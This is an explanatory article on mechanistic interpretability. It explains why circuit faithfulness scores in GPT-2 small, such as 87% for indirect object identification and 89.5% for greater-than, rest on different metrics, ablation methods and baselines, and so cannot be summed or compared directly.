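# Why faithfulness scores of separate circuits in GPT-2 small cannot simply be summed

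## What is a circuit's faithfulness score, and why would anyone add several up?

A circuit is a part of a neural network that carries out one task, such as predicting the name of the person who receives a gift. Its faithfulness score measures how much of the whole network's performance on that task remains when a researcher switches off everything outside the circuit. Both ideas come from mechanistic interpretability, a branch of machine-learning research that tries to reconstruct the algorithms inside trained models from their weights and internal activity. According to *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024), the model that circuit researchers study most often is GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Its small size appeals to researchers because they can switch off its parts one at a time and see what happens.

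### The parts of GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small takes in text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It has 12 layers and about 124 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Each layer has 12 attention heads followed by one multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer, so the model has 144 heads and 12 MLP layers. An attention head moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. An MLP layer transforms the information at each token position separately.

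The residual stream connects these parts. It is a vector of 768 numbers at every token position, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. The stream starts as the embedding, which encodes the token and its position. Each head and each MLP layer then computes an output from the stream and adds it back, so at any depth the stream equals the embedding plus all the outputs so far. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the stream into one raw score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A standard formula converts the logits into probabilities, and the token with the highest logit gets the highest probability.

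Because the outputs add, a researcher can replace one head's output and leave the rest of the sum alone. This is why a head or an MLP layer counts as a component, a unit that one can switch off separately. But each component applies a non-additive computation to what the earlier ones have left in the residual stream, so changing an early component also changes what many later ones do.

An edge connects one component's output to another component's input. Every component has edges to all the later ones. A head has three separate inputs. The query and key determine which positions it takes information from, and the value determines what information it takes. Edges therefore far outnumber components, and *Have Faith in Faithfulness* reports 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small.

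A circuit is a subset of these components or edges that, according to the researchers who propose it, carries out one task. Everything else in the model is the circuit's complement. A task here is a set of prompts together with a metric for how well the model completes them. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure. Researchers pick a behaviour, write prompts that call for it, choose a metric and decide how finely to divide the model. Then they remove one piece after another for as long as the metric holds up. According to the paper, researchers work task by task because explaining a language model on all the inputs it was trained for was intractable, though they had done this for a few small models.

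### The indirect object identification circuit

Later work returns most often to the circuit that Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) present in *Interpretability in the Wild*. Its task is indirect object identification (IOI). For example, in the prompt "While Mary and John were working at the store, John gave a drink to", the right next token is "Mary", the indirect object, and the plausible wrong one is "John", the subject. Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 such templates, drawing names from a list of 100 English first names, and places and objects from lists of common words. A simple algorithm solves all of them by listing the names so far (Mary, John, John), removing the one that occurs twice, and returning the one that remains.

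The proposed circuit does roughly this with 26 attention heads in seven classes. At the second "John", three duplicate token heads and four induction heads detect that the name has appeared before, and the induction heads rely on input from two previous token heads. Four S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry the signal to the end of the prompt, where it steers three name mover heads away from "John", and the name movers copy "Mary" to the output. The remaining heads are two negative name movers, which push against the right answer, and eight backup name movers, which take over when the regular ones are off.

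### How the score of 87% comes about

To test a proposed circuit, researchers ablate its complement, the components outside the circuit. To ablate a component is to replace its activation, the output it produces on a given prompt, with one that doesn't carry the usual information.

- Zero ablation replaces the activation by zero.
- Mean ablation replaces it by its average over a set of prompts, called the reference distribution.
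- Resample ablation replaces it by its value on another prompt.

Projects use different ablation methods, as Conmy and colleagues point out, and the choice affects how much information the ablated components still pass on. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation and calculated their score in four steps.

1. They ran the intact model on IOI prompts and subtracted the logit of the wrong name from the logit of the right one. Over 100,000 prompts this logit difference averaged 3.56.
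2. They wrote a second set of prompts on the same templates, with three unrelated names in place of two. No name occurs twice in these, so there is no single right answer. On this set they computed each head's average activation, separately for each template.
3. They ran the model on IOI prompts again and held every head outside the circuit at its average from step 2. They applied this position by position, so that even a head inside the circuit ran freely only at the token where it does its job.
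4. They averaged the logit difference once more. It now fell short of the full model's by 0.46.

The rest is arithmetic. The circuit's average logit difference is 3.56 − 0.46 = 3.10, and 3.10 / 3.56 = 0.87.

This percentage is a logit-difference recovery: the circuit's average logit difference as a percentage of the full model's. It is not the share of prompts on which the circuit gets the answer right. The intact model prefers "Mary" to "John" on 99.3% of prompts, and the logit difference measures how strongly. On a prompt with exactly the average difference, 3.56 corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name over the wrong one, and 3.10 to odds of about 22 to 1. The metric compares only the two names, but the model's actual prediction also depends on other words, and the intact model gives the right name an average probability of only 49%.

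Wang and colleagues did not ablate the MLP layers when they tested the 26 heads, so all 12 layers kept running. When they switched off every MLP layer after the first, the model could no longer perform the task. The 87% is therefore the score for the 26 heads plus the 12 MLP layers, although descriptions of the circuit list only the heads.

Where a circuit consists of edges, the same test needs finer control, because a component may receive some of its inputs through the circuit and others from outside it. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* handles this with pairs of prompts. The clean input calls for the behaviour ("The keys on the cabinet" calls for "are"), and the corrupted input is a near copy that changes the right answer ("The key on the cabinet" calls for "is"). During the test run on the clean input, each component receives

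Σ [ i · z + (1 − i) · z′ ],

where the sum runs over all its incoming edges, z is what the earlier component puts out in the current run, and z′ is what it put out on the corrupted input. The switch i is 1 for an edge inside the circuit and 0 for an edge outside it. With every switch at 1 this is an ordinary run on the clean input, and with every switch at 0 it amounts to a run on the corrupted one. The circuit is faithful if the metric stays close to the full model's value even though most switches are at 0.

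A faithfulness score generally measures how closely a circuit matches the full model on the task metric when the rest of the model is ablated. Researchers need this evidence first, because if the circuit behaves differently from the full model, an explanation of the circuit may describe something the model does not do.

### Several scores near 90%

GPT-2 small also has published circuits for tasks other than IOI. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) uses prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any number above 32 is a sensible continuation. Its circuit consists of a few attention heads and the last four MLP layers, and it keeps 89.5% of the margin by which the model favours later years over earlier ones. *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) studies three-letter acronyms ("The Chief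 Executive Officer" gives "CEO") and finds a circuit of eight heads. Mean-ablating every other head slightly improved the model's performance.

As long as researchers explain language models one task at a time, any account of the whole model has to be built from separate circuits like these. Each circuit has a faithfulness score expressed as a percentage, so adding the scores seems like a natural way to combine the results.

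The scores for just two circuits, IOI and greater-than, sum to 176.5%, so the sum can't be the share of the model that we understand, which is at most 100%. Their average, about 88%, measures how well a typical circuit does on its own task. It can't measure how much of the model we understand either, because it doesn't depend on how many such circuits we have found.

A meaningful total would have to be a share of something that all the circuits draw on, and it is not obvious what that is. It could be the share of GPT-2 small's behaviour on text that the circuits reproduce, but calculating this would require a weight for each task, which the faithfulness scores don't include. Suppose, for illustration, that IOI and greater-than each made up one thousandth of the predictions the model has to make. The two circuits would then cover about 0.18% of its behaviour, although their scores add up to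 176.5%. Even this assumes that a score obtained on a few templates holds for every other wording of the task, which is doubtful. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (2025) starts from a circuit for the simplest case, a singular subject given by name, and then adds plurals, negation, pronouns and other variations. Combining them all took an expansion of 125 heads, and the resulting circuit still reached an accuracy of only 0.80, against 1.00 for the full model.

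A total might instead be a share of the model's components, but that share depends on the unit counted and the test used. The IOI circuit has 26 of the 144 heads, or 18%. Wang and colleagues give its size as 1.1% because they count pairs of a head and a token position, and include each head only at the positions where it performs its function. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a different test on the same model. They looked for the smallest number of heads that must be transplanted from a run on another prompt for the output to follow that other prompt. For IOI they found three, about 2% of the heads.

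Head counts for different tasks cannot be summed either. Five of the eight acronym heads are also among the 26 IOI heads, so the two circuits together contain 29 heads, not 34. Circuits in larger models can overlap much more. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks in five such models and found that the circuits shared most of their heads and MLP layers. Ablating one task's circuit damaged performance on another task about as much as ablating the other task's own circuit did. We may therefore learn more from such circuits about which components the model needs for almost any task than about how it performs any of the six.

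The third possibility is the share of the model's computation that has been explained. This is probably closest to what people mean by the share of a model that they understand, and it is the hardest to determine from a circuit. Placing a head in the IOI circuit explains only one of that head's jobs. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) examines every head in GPT-2 small and estimates that at least 90% of them have several unrelated roles. A head may therefore count as explained in the tally of components while most of what it does remains unexplained. The IOI circuit also depends on the MLP layers, whose effect Wang and colleagues list among the things they do not understand. A faithfulness score does not reflect these gaps because it compares only outputs. Two circuits that produce the same average logit difference get the same score, even if every step of one is understood and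 the other relies on twelve unexplained layers.

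## Do the published percentages measure the same quantity?

The published percentages measure different quantities. The 87% for the IOI circuit is a fraction of the difference between two logits, and the 89.5% for the greater-than circuit is a fraction of the difference between two sums of probabilities. Other work on GPT-2 small measures how far apart two whole probability distributions are, which does not give a percentage. Even papers that use the same metric can average it over prompts differently, and this choice alone changes the IOI circuit's score considerably.

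### What the logit difference leaves out

GPT-2 small's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, and on each IOI prompt the logit difference compares two of them. The formula that turns logits into probabilities shows what drops out. It gives a token with logit ℓ the probability e^ℓ / Z, where Z is the sum of e^ℓ over the whole vocabulary. Z is the same for both names, so it cancels when we divide one probability by the other:

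ℓ(Mary) − ℓ(John) = ln [ p(Mary) / p(John) ].

The logit difference is the logarithm of the ratio of the two names' probabilities, and no other token affects it. So the model can almost always give the right name a higher probability than the wrong one, even though the right name's average probability is only 49%.

Suppose ablating the complement lowers the logits of both names by 2 and changes nothing else. The logit difference stays at 3.56, so the circuit scores 100%. But on a prompt where the intact model gives "Mary" a probability of 49%, that probability falls to about 12%, and another word may well become the top prediction. A circuit could lose much of what makes the model expect a name at this point in the sentence and still get a perfect score. This helps when studying how the model chooses between two names, because the metric filters out everything unrelated to that choice, but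 it is a problem if the score is read as a share of what the model does on these prompts.

The IOI paper also shows how far the metrics can diverge on real prompts. Wang and colleagues inserted an extra sentence that mentioned one of the two people again. When it mentioned the subject, the average logit difference hardly moved, from 3.55 to 3.64, while the probability of the right name rose from 49% to 59%. When it mentioned the indirect object ("Mary had a good day"), the model did worse on all three of their measures, but by very different amounts:

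- The logit difference fell to 1.23, which is 35% of its original value.
- The probability of the right name fell to 36%, which is 73% of its original value.
- The share of prompts on which the model preferred the right name fell to 76.6%, which is 77% of its original value.

These numbers come from the intact model on altered prompts, not from a circuit. But if an ablation changed the output in the same way, the circuit's score would be 35%, 73% or 77%, depending on the metric.

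Even "logit difference" refers to several formulas. In the acronym study, García-Carrasco and colleagues subtract the logit of the highest-scoring wrong capital letter from the correct letter's logit, so the wrong letter used can differ between the full model and the circuit. For subject–verb agreement, *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes a version that adds up the logits of all singular verbs and subtracts those of all plural ones.

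### The greater-than circuit

Comparing two tokens would not work for the greater-than task, because most of its prompts have many right answers. If the war began in 1732, every number from 33 to 99 is acceptable. Hanna and colleagues generated 10,000 prompts for their greater-than study. They replaced "war" with other nouns from a list of 120 and varied both the century and the start year. Their main metric is the probability difference,

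Σ p(y) over all y > YY − Σ p(y) over all y ≤ YY,

where YY is the last two digits of the start year and p(y) is the probability of the two-digit number y as the next token. The result is 1 if the model puts all its probability on later years and −1 if it puts all of it on the start year and earlier ones. Probability that goes to any other token counts for neither side and pulls the result towards 0. So, unlike the logit difference, this metric does react when both groups of answers lose probability to the rest of the vocabulary.

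The full model averages 81.7%, with a standard deviation of 19.3 percentage points between prompts. Hanna and colleagues' circuit consists of seven attention heads in layers 5 to 9 and the last four MLP layers, 8 to 11 (layers are numbered from 0). At the end of the prompt, the heads attend to the start year and pass it to the MLP layers. MLP layers 9 and 10 then raise the logits of the years after it. MLP layer 11 does something similar, but mainly for the first 50 years or so, which seems to limit how long a war can last.

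To test the circuit, the researchers made a copy of each prompt with the start year changed to end in 01, and fed activations from this copy through every connection outside the circuit. Since almost any end year is later than 01, these activations push the model towards answers that are too early for the real prompt. The circuit still reached a probability difference of 72.7%, which the paper reports as 89.5% of the original performance. Dividing the two published probability differences gives 89.0%. Rounding does not explain this half-point gap, but the gap is small compared with the differences described below.

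Hanna and colleagues used a second metric, cutoff sharpness, because a model that always answered 99 would get a perfect probability difference without reading the start year. Cutoff sharpness is p(YY + 1) − p(YY − 1), the increase in probability from the year just before the start year to the year just after it. It averages 6.0% for the full model and 8% for the circuit, a recovery of about 133%. The same circuit scores 89.5% or 133% in the same experiment, depending on the metric, and both metrics are reasonable ways to check whether the model compares years.

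### Converting between logits and probabilities

The greater-than task is scored by a difference of probabilities, which cannot exceed 1. The full model scores 0.817, so no circuit could recover more than 1 / 0.817, or 122%, of its performance. A difference of logits has no such limit, and when Conmy and colleagues used search algorithms to maximise it on IOI prompts, some of the resulting circuits scored above 15, roughly four times the full model's value.

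Also, once a model is fairly sure of its answer, a large change in logits produces only a small change in probabilities. A rough conversion shows how much this affects the two best-known scores.

For IOI, we can convert the odds of 35 to 1 and 22 to 1 to probabilities. If we consider only the two names, the right one is 94.5 percentage points more probable than the wrong one in the full model and 91.4 points more probable in the circuit. On this scale, the circuit recovers 97% of the full model's difference.

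For greater-than, we can convert in the other direction, from a probability difference to log odds, if we assume that all the probability falls on two-digit numbers. The full model's difference of 81.7% then means 90.85% for later years and 9.15% for the others, which gives log odds of 2.30. The circuit's difference of 72.7% gives 1.84, so the circuit recovers 80% of the full model's log odds.

| Circuit | Published score | Both as log odds | Both as probability differences |
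|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 87% | 87% | 97% |
| Greater-than | 89.5% | 80% | 89% |

The converted figures are approximate because the conversion treats an average over many prompts as if it described a single prompt. The greater-than circuit has a slightly higher published score, but the IOI circuit scores seven or eight points higher when both are converted to either common scale. The two published percentages seem to be close largely because they use different units.

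### KL divergence

Conmy and colleagues wanted a metric that works for any next-token task, without a list of right and wrong answers. They chose the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · ln [ P(y) / Q(y) ].

Here P(y) is the probability the full model gives token y, Q(y) is the probability the circuit gives it, and the sum is over the whole vocabulary. The divergence is 0 if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, with no upper limit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) points out that it is sensitive to changes beyond a single pair of tokens. In the example where both names' logits fall by 2, the logit-difference recovery stays at 100% but the KL divergence rises from 0 to about 0.44.

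For scale, the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69, when the full model assigns "Mary" a probability of 1 and the circuit assigns "Mary" and "John" 0.5 each.

The choice of metric also affects which components end up in a circuit. Conmy and colleagues' search algorithm, Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC), works backwards from the output, testing one edge at a time. It permanently removes an edge if ablating it raises the KL divergence from the full model by less than a chosen threshold.

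ACDC's objective affects whether it keeps the negative name mover heads, which push against the right answer. When ACDC maximises the logit difference, cutting such a head improves the score, so ACDC removes it. When it minimises the KL divergence, cutting the head counts against the circuit because it makes the circuit more confident than the full model. In Conmy and colleagues' runs, maximising the logit difference did not recover the negative heads at any threshold. Minimising the KL divergence did, but only at a very low threshold, and the resulting circuit of 443 edges also included several heads that Wang and colleagues do not list. KL divergence is therefore better at finding components that work against the task, but in practice it does not separate them cleanly from other components.

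Conmy and colleagues also measured the two circuits from earlier work in both units, using resample ablation on edges. Their version of the IOI circuit had a logit difference of 3.24 against the full model's 4.11, a recovery of 79%, and a KL divergence of 0.44. The greater-than circuit had a probability difference of 72% against the full model's 84%, a recovery of 86%, and a KL divergence of 0.078. The recoveries differ by seven percentage points, while the IOI circuit's KL divergence from the full model is more than five times the greater-than circuit's.

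There is no standard way to convert a KL divergence into a percentage. *MechRL* (2026), which trains an agent to remove edges from GPT-2 small, uses

1 − KL / KL(all edges cut),

which gives 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a circuit with no edges. (The next section deals with what such a zero point means.) This score cannot exceed 100%, because the divergence is never negative. A logit-difference recovery can, so the two percentages do not even have the same range.

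### Ratio of averages or average of ratios

A score for a whole task summarises many prompts, and there are two obvious ways to calculate it. Let F(x) be the circuit's logit difference on prompt x and M(x) the full model's. Wang and colleagues average first and then divide:

100 × mean of F(x) / mean of M(x).

The alternative is to work out a percentage for each prompt and average those:

100 × mean of [ F(x) / M(x) ].

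An invented example with two prompts shows how far apart the results can be.

| | Full model | Circuit | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 75% |
| Prompt 2 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 150% |
| Average | 3.5 | 3.0 | |

The ratio of the averages is 3.0 / 3.5, or 86%. The average of the ratios is (75% + 150%) / 2, or 112.5%. The results differ because the ratio of the averages weights each prompt by the full model's logit difference, so prompt 1 counts six times as much as prompt 2.

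Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tried both methods on the IOI circuit and found that averaging the per-prompt percentages gave a substantially higher score. Both methods are valid, but the first gives the share of the total logit difference that the circuit preserves, while the second gives the average of the shares it preserves on individual prompts. Individual prompts can distort the per-prompt average much more easily. If the full model's logit difference on some prompt is 0.01 and the circuit's is 1, that prompt contributes 10,000%, and Miller and colleagues found outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. If the full model slightly prefers the wrong name and the circuit prefers the right one, the percentage is negative even though the circuit has the better answer.

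Not all later papers follow Wang and colleagues in averaging before dividing. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* defines faithfulness for a single pair of clean and corrupted prompts, so averaging this score over a dataset would mean averaging ratios.

### The spread between prompts

Scores also vary widely among prompts that are not outliers. Miller and colleagues found that the interquartile range, which contains the middle half of the prompts, was up to 50 percentage points wide for the IOI circuit. They conclude that the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour on average but fails to do so on many individual prompts.

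The circuit falls well short of the model on some prompts and overshoots it on others, so it is seriously misleading to read the 87% average as meaning that the circuit does most of what the model does on each prompt. Miller and colleagues argue that a good circuit's scores should have low variance as well as a good average, because otherwise its components may have been chosen partly to balance high scores against low ones.

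Some of the spread comes from the order of names in the IOI prompts, which researchers label ABBA or BABA, where A is the right answer. "While Mary and John were working at the store, John gave a drink to" is an ABBA prompt. Swapping the first two names ("While John and Mary were working...") makes it a BABA prompt with the same answer. Wang and colleagues' score combines both orders. When Miller and colleagues separated them, the circuit scored consistently higher on BABA.

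*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern for circuits that an algorithm extracted from GPT-2, each with 5% of the model's edges. A circuit extracted from ABBA prompts had a faithfulness of −0.12 on ABBA prompts and 0.20 on BABA prompts. A circuit extracted from BABA prompts had a faithfulness of −0.25 on ABBA prompts and 0.12 on BABA prompts. These are poor circuits, so their exact values mean little, but even the circuit extracted from ABBA prompts did better on BABA prompts. An overall IOI score therefore depends on the mix of the two orders, and a researcher could raise it by including more BABA prompts.

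### Scores above 100% and below 0%

A logit-difference recovery above 100% means the logit difference between the right and wrong answers is larger in the circuit than in the full model. This can happen when the ablation removes components that normally reduce that difference. A negative recovery means the circuit gives the wrong answer the higher logit, where the full model gives it to the right answer. Probability differences can also be negative. When Hanna and colleagues reversed their greater-than experiment, corrupting the circuit and leaving the rest of the model alone, the probability difference fell to −36.6%, or −45% of the full model's.

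Circuits that score 80% and 120% are equally faithful, because both miss the full model's value by the same amount, in opposite directions. But their average is 100%, and when the scores are added, the surplus of one offsets the deficit of the other. Either calculation would give a higher result when a circuit exaggerates the model's behaviour.

A larger circuit does not necessarily have a higher score either. Wang and colleagues compared their 26-head circuit with a simpler one of 13 heads, which leaves out the negative and backup name movers and some of the duplicate token and induction heads. The simpler circuit's logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, an error of about 3%, compared with 13% for the larger circuit. They still preferred the larger circuit because it behaved more like the full model when they removed random sets of heads, or whole classes of heads, from both.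 If a more complete circuit can have a lower faithfulness score, the score is a poor measure of how much of the task we have explained.

### The published scores side by side

The table lists the main GPT-2 small results discussed so far. The fifth column gives the unit that the researchers kept or ablated when testing each circuit.

| Paper | Task | Metric | Ablation | Unit | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
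| Wang and colleagues | IOI | Logit difference between the two names | Mean | Heads at specific token positions | 87% |
| Hanna and colleagues | Greater-than | Probability difference between later and other years | Resample | Paths through heads and MLP layers | 89.5% |
| García-Carrasco and colleagues | Acronyms | Logit difference from the best wrong letter | Mean | Heads | About the full model's level (2.22) |
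| Conmy and colleagues | IOI (existing circuit) | KL divergence; logit difference | Resample | Edges | 0.44; 3.24 of 4.11 |
| Conmy and colleagues | Greater-than (existing circuit) | KL divergence; probability difference | Resample | Edges | 0.078; 72% of 84% |
| Hanna and colleagues | IOI, greater-than and four others | Logit or probability difference, depending on the task | Resample | Edges | Normalised faithfulness, with a target of at least 85% |

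*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (last row) uses the logit difference for three tasks and the probability difference for the other three. Because these metrics have different ranges, Hanna and colleagues rescale the results so that the full model scores 1 on every task. Rescaling doesn't turn probabilities into logits, so the stretching described above remains.

Only two papers in the table, *Have Faith in Faithfulness* and the one by Conmy and colleagues, use the same metric, ablation and unit for the same tasks, and even these two report their results on different scales. Miller and colleagues compared the ablation procedures of seven earlier studies of GPT-2 small and other models and found no two alike.

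Results that look comparable may also use different formulas. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) reports a probability difference for the greater-than task, as the original study does. But it leaves the start year out of the wrong answers and calculates probabilities as if 00 to 99 were the only possible tokens. Because of the second change, probability given to other tokens no longer lowers the score. A circuit that gave later years 40%, earlier years 10% and unrelated words 50% would score 30% by the original formula and 60% by the Edge Pruning formula.

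Scores also depend on whether a test ablates individual edges or whole components. A circuit may consist of particular edges, but researchers often test it by keeping all of its components' outgoing connections. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* warns that this can inflate the score, because the components can then use connections outside the proposed circuit. For example, Wang and colleagues describe how the heads in the IOI circuit pass information to one another, but they obtained the 87% by ablating whole heads, so connections between the circuit's heads that their description leaves out remained active.

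## What counts as zero, and who chose it?

A faithfulness percentage needs one value that counts as 100% and another that counts as 0%. Most circuit papers use the full model's score as 100%, but they use different values for 0%. When Wang and colleagues divided 3.10 by 3.56 to get 87%, they set 0% at a logit difference of zero, where the model gives the two names equal logits. Other researchers use the full model's score on corrupted inputs, or the score of a model with every head ablated. This choice can change the same circuit's percentage by ten points or more.

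### Normalised faithfulness

In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna and colleagues put the results for all six tasks on a common scale. For each task they use three numbers:

- b is the full model's score on the clean inputs.
- b′ is the full model's score on the corrupted inputs. This is the baseline score.
- m is the circuit's score on the clean inputs, with everything outside it ablated.

The scaled score should be 1 when m = b and 0 when m = b′, and it should rise evenly in between. The straight line through those two points is

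normalised faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′).

Using b′ as the zero point makes sense because testing a circuit with no edges amounts to running the full model on the corrupted input, which gives exactly b′. An empty circuit therefore scores 0%, and the whole model scores 100%.

Since m − b′ equals (b − b′) − (b − m), we can also write the formula as

1 − (b − m) / (b − b′).

The numerator, b − m, is the circuit's shortfall, and it does not contain the baseline, b′. The denominator, b − b′, is the gap between the full model's clean and corrupted scores. A lower baseline widens this gap, so the same shortfall lowers the circuit's faithfulness score by fewer percentage points.

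For the IOI circuit, b is 3.56 and m is 3.10, so the shortfall is 0.46. Here is what happens with three hypothetical baselines:

| Baseline b′ | What the model does at 0% | Gap | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Still leans towards the right name | 2.56 | 82% |
| 0 | Has no preference | 3.56 | 87% |
| −3.56 | Prefers the wrong name as strongly as it normally prefers the right one | 7.12 | 93.5% |

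Only the baseline changed. The same circuit would score 0% with a baseline of 3.10, and as close to 100% as we like with a low enough baseline.

In a real experiment, switching to different corrupted inputs would usually change m as well, because those inputs also supply the replacement activations. Activations that favour the wrong name may lower the circuit's score while the wider gap raises its percentage. The table shows only the effect of the gap.

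### The corrupted inputs of six tasks

Whoever writes the corrupted prompts thereby chooses the baseline. Hanna and colleagues wrote theirs differently for each of the six tasks.

For IOI, they replaced the second "John" with a third name, such as "Sally". "Mary" and "John" now each occur once, so almost nothing in the prompt makes one a more likely completion than the other.

For three other tasks, the corrupted prompt calls for the opposite answer. "Tirana, the capital of" becomes "Brasilia, the capital of", so the model's answer changes from "Albania" to "Brazil". In subject–verb agreement, "keys" becomes "key". The gender-bias task measures how strongly GPT-2 small favors "she" over "he" after "The nurse said that", and the corrupted prompt replaces "nurse" with "man". For professions that the model associates with men, the researchers did the reverse.

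The remaining two tasks fall in between. For greater-than, the start year changes to 01, as in the original study. This favours years that are too early, but the model can still pick one late enough to be correct. In the hypernymy task, the model must name an item's category ("diamonds, and other" should be followed by "gems"), and the corrupted prompt names an item from another category, such as cars.

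The table gives the full model's scores on both kinds of input and two figures calculated from them. The first is the normalised faithfulness of a circuit with no preference (m = 0). The second is the share of the full model's clean score that a circuit keeps if its normalised faithfulness is exactly 85%, the level Hanna and colleagues aimed for.

| Task | Metric | Clean (b) | Corrupted (b′) | Score for no preference | Share of b kept at 85% |
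|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Logit difference | 3.80 | 0.03 | −1% | 85% |
| Hypernymy | Probability difference | 0.21 | −0.07 | 25% | 80% |
| Greater-than | Probability difference | 0.81 | −0.46 | 36% | 76% |
| Subject–verb agreement | Probability difference | 0.16 | −0.16 | 50% | 70% |
| Capital and country | Logit difference | 6.12 | −6.72 | 52% | 69% |
| Gender bias | Logit difference | 0.88 | −3.22 | 79% | 30% |

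If a corrupted input exactly reverses the model's preference, then b′ = −b and the gap is 2b. The score loses (b − m) / 2b instead of (b − m) / b, so the shortfall counts half as much. The subject–verb agreement task fits this case to two decimals, and the capital and country task comes close.

The gender bias task is a more extreme case. The word "nurse" makes "she" only somewhat more likely, while "man" makes "he" almost certain, so the corrupted score is much further from zero than the clean one. The gap between the two scores is 4.7 times the clean score. A circuit that gave "he" and "she" equal odds, and so showed none of the bias, would still score 79%. To reach 85%, it would need a logit difference of only 0.27, or odds of about 1.3 to 1 for the stereotyped pronoun, compared with 2.4 to 1 in the full model.

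A reversed baseline gives a sensible measure of how much of the swing from one answer to the other the circuit controls. A circuit that moves the model from a firm "Brazil" to indecision between Brazil and Albania covers about half of that swing. But this measure differs from the share of the model's preference for Albania that the circuit reproduces, and both are called faithfulness.

We can apply these baselines to the two best-known circuits, although the prompt sets differ slightly from the original ones. The IOI circuit's faithfulness stays at 87%, because its baseline of 0.03 is almost the zero that Wang and colleagues used implicitly. The greater-than circuit has a probability difference of 72.7%, compared with 81.7% for the full model, and its faithfulness rises from 89% to 93%.

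The corrupted prompt also determines which behaviour the percentage measures. For multiple-choice questions, Wu and Barez (2025), in *Query Circuits*, replaced the question with "Which is the most possible answer?" and kept the options, so the circuit has to account for how the model connects the question to the options. An earlier benchmark kept the question and changed the option labels from letters to numbers, and Wu and Barez report that circuits found this way consist mainly of edges that match labels. Two circuits could both score 85% on the same exam question, one for using the question's content and the other for finding the right letter.

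### When the gap is small

Dividing by b − b′ causes trouble when b and b′ are close. Wu and Barez looked for circuits that explain a model's answer to a single prompt. They report three examples from marketing questions put to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta. Their metric is the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the three wrong ones.

| Question | Clean (b) | Corrupted (b′) | Circuit (m) | Normalised faithfulness |
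|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.15 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.32 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.57 |

On question 1, the circuit's score differs from the full model's by only 0.14, but its faithfulness is 215% because the full model scores just 0.12 higher on the real prompt than on the corrupted one. On question 2, the full model does better on the corrupted prompt, so this gap is negative. The circuit's faithfulness is therefore above 100%, even though it does worse than the full model does on either prompt.

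Wu and Barez propose a bounded alternative, which they call normalised deviation faithfulness:

1 − min( |(b − m) / (b − b′)|, 1 ).

It always lies between 0 and 1, and it penalises a circuit equally for exceeding the model's score and for falling short of it, so an overshoot on one prompt can no longer make up for a shortfall on another. But the formula still divides by the same gap, so the three hypothetical IOI baselines again give 82%, 87% and 93.5%.

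Small gaps also distort scores in GPT-2 small. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* examines circuits of about 826 edges for subject–verb agreement, each extracted for a single prompt. Most came close to the full model, but one missed it by 20 times the gap. Extreme values like this usually occurred where the gap was near zero, even though the circuits' errors in the metric's own units tended to be smaller on prompts with small gaps. The paper therefore warns against comparing normalised scores across prompts, but describes them as useful for following how a circuit improves as it grows.

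### Ablating everything

The zero point can also be the score of the model with all its components ablated. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) does this for circuits made of attention heads, replacing b′ in the formula with the score of a model in which every head is ablated.

Resample ablation of every edge gives the same zero as running the model on the corrupted inputs. Mean or zero ablation may give a different zero, because it can put the model in a state that no actual prompt produces. If only the heads are ablated, the 0% baseline also includes whatever the model can do without them.

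The percentage that MechRL derives from the KL divergence has a zero of this kind. It is normalised faithfulness with b set to 0, the full model's divergence from itself, and b′ set to the divergence after cutting all edges. A circuit with a divergence of 0.44, the value that Conmy and colleagues measured for IOI, would score 56% if cutting all edges gave a divergence of 1, and 89% if it gave 4. Such a score therefore depends heavily on how far the model's output diverges when all edges are cut.

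The fully ablated model is not always the worst case. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) removed the IOI and greater-than circuits from GPT-2 small and compared the damage with that from removing everything. Removing the whole model did less damage than removing only the circuit when the replacement activations came from corrupted inputs, but not when they were set to zero. Zero is a reference point on faithfulness scales rather than a minimum, and published scores go well below it. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, a circuit extracted from IOI prompts with three people has a faithfulness of −0.85 on those same prompts.

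### Random circuits

A circuit of the same size with randomly chosen edges is a more demanding baseline than an empty circuit, which is easy to beat. A score of 60% means little if random edges reach 55%. Shi and colleagues make this criticism of the original IOI score, saying its significance is unclear without a reference point.

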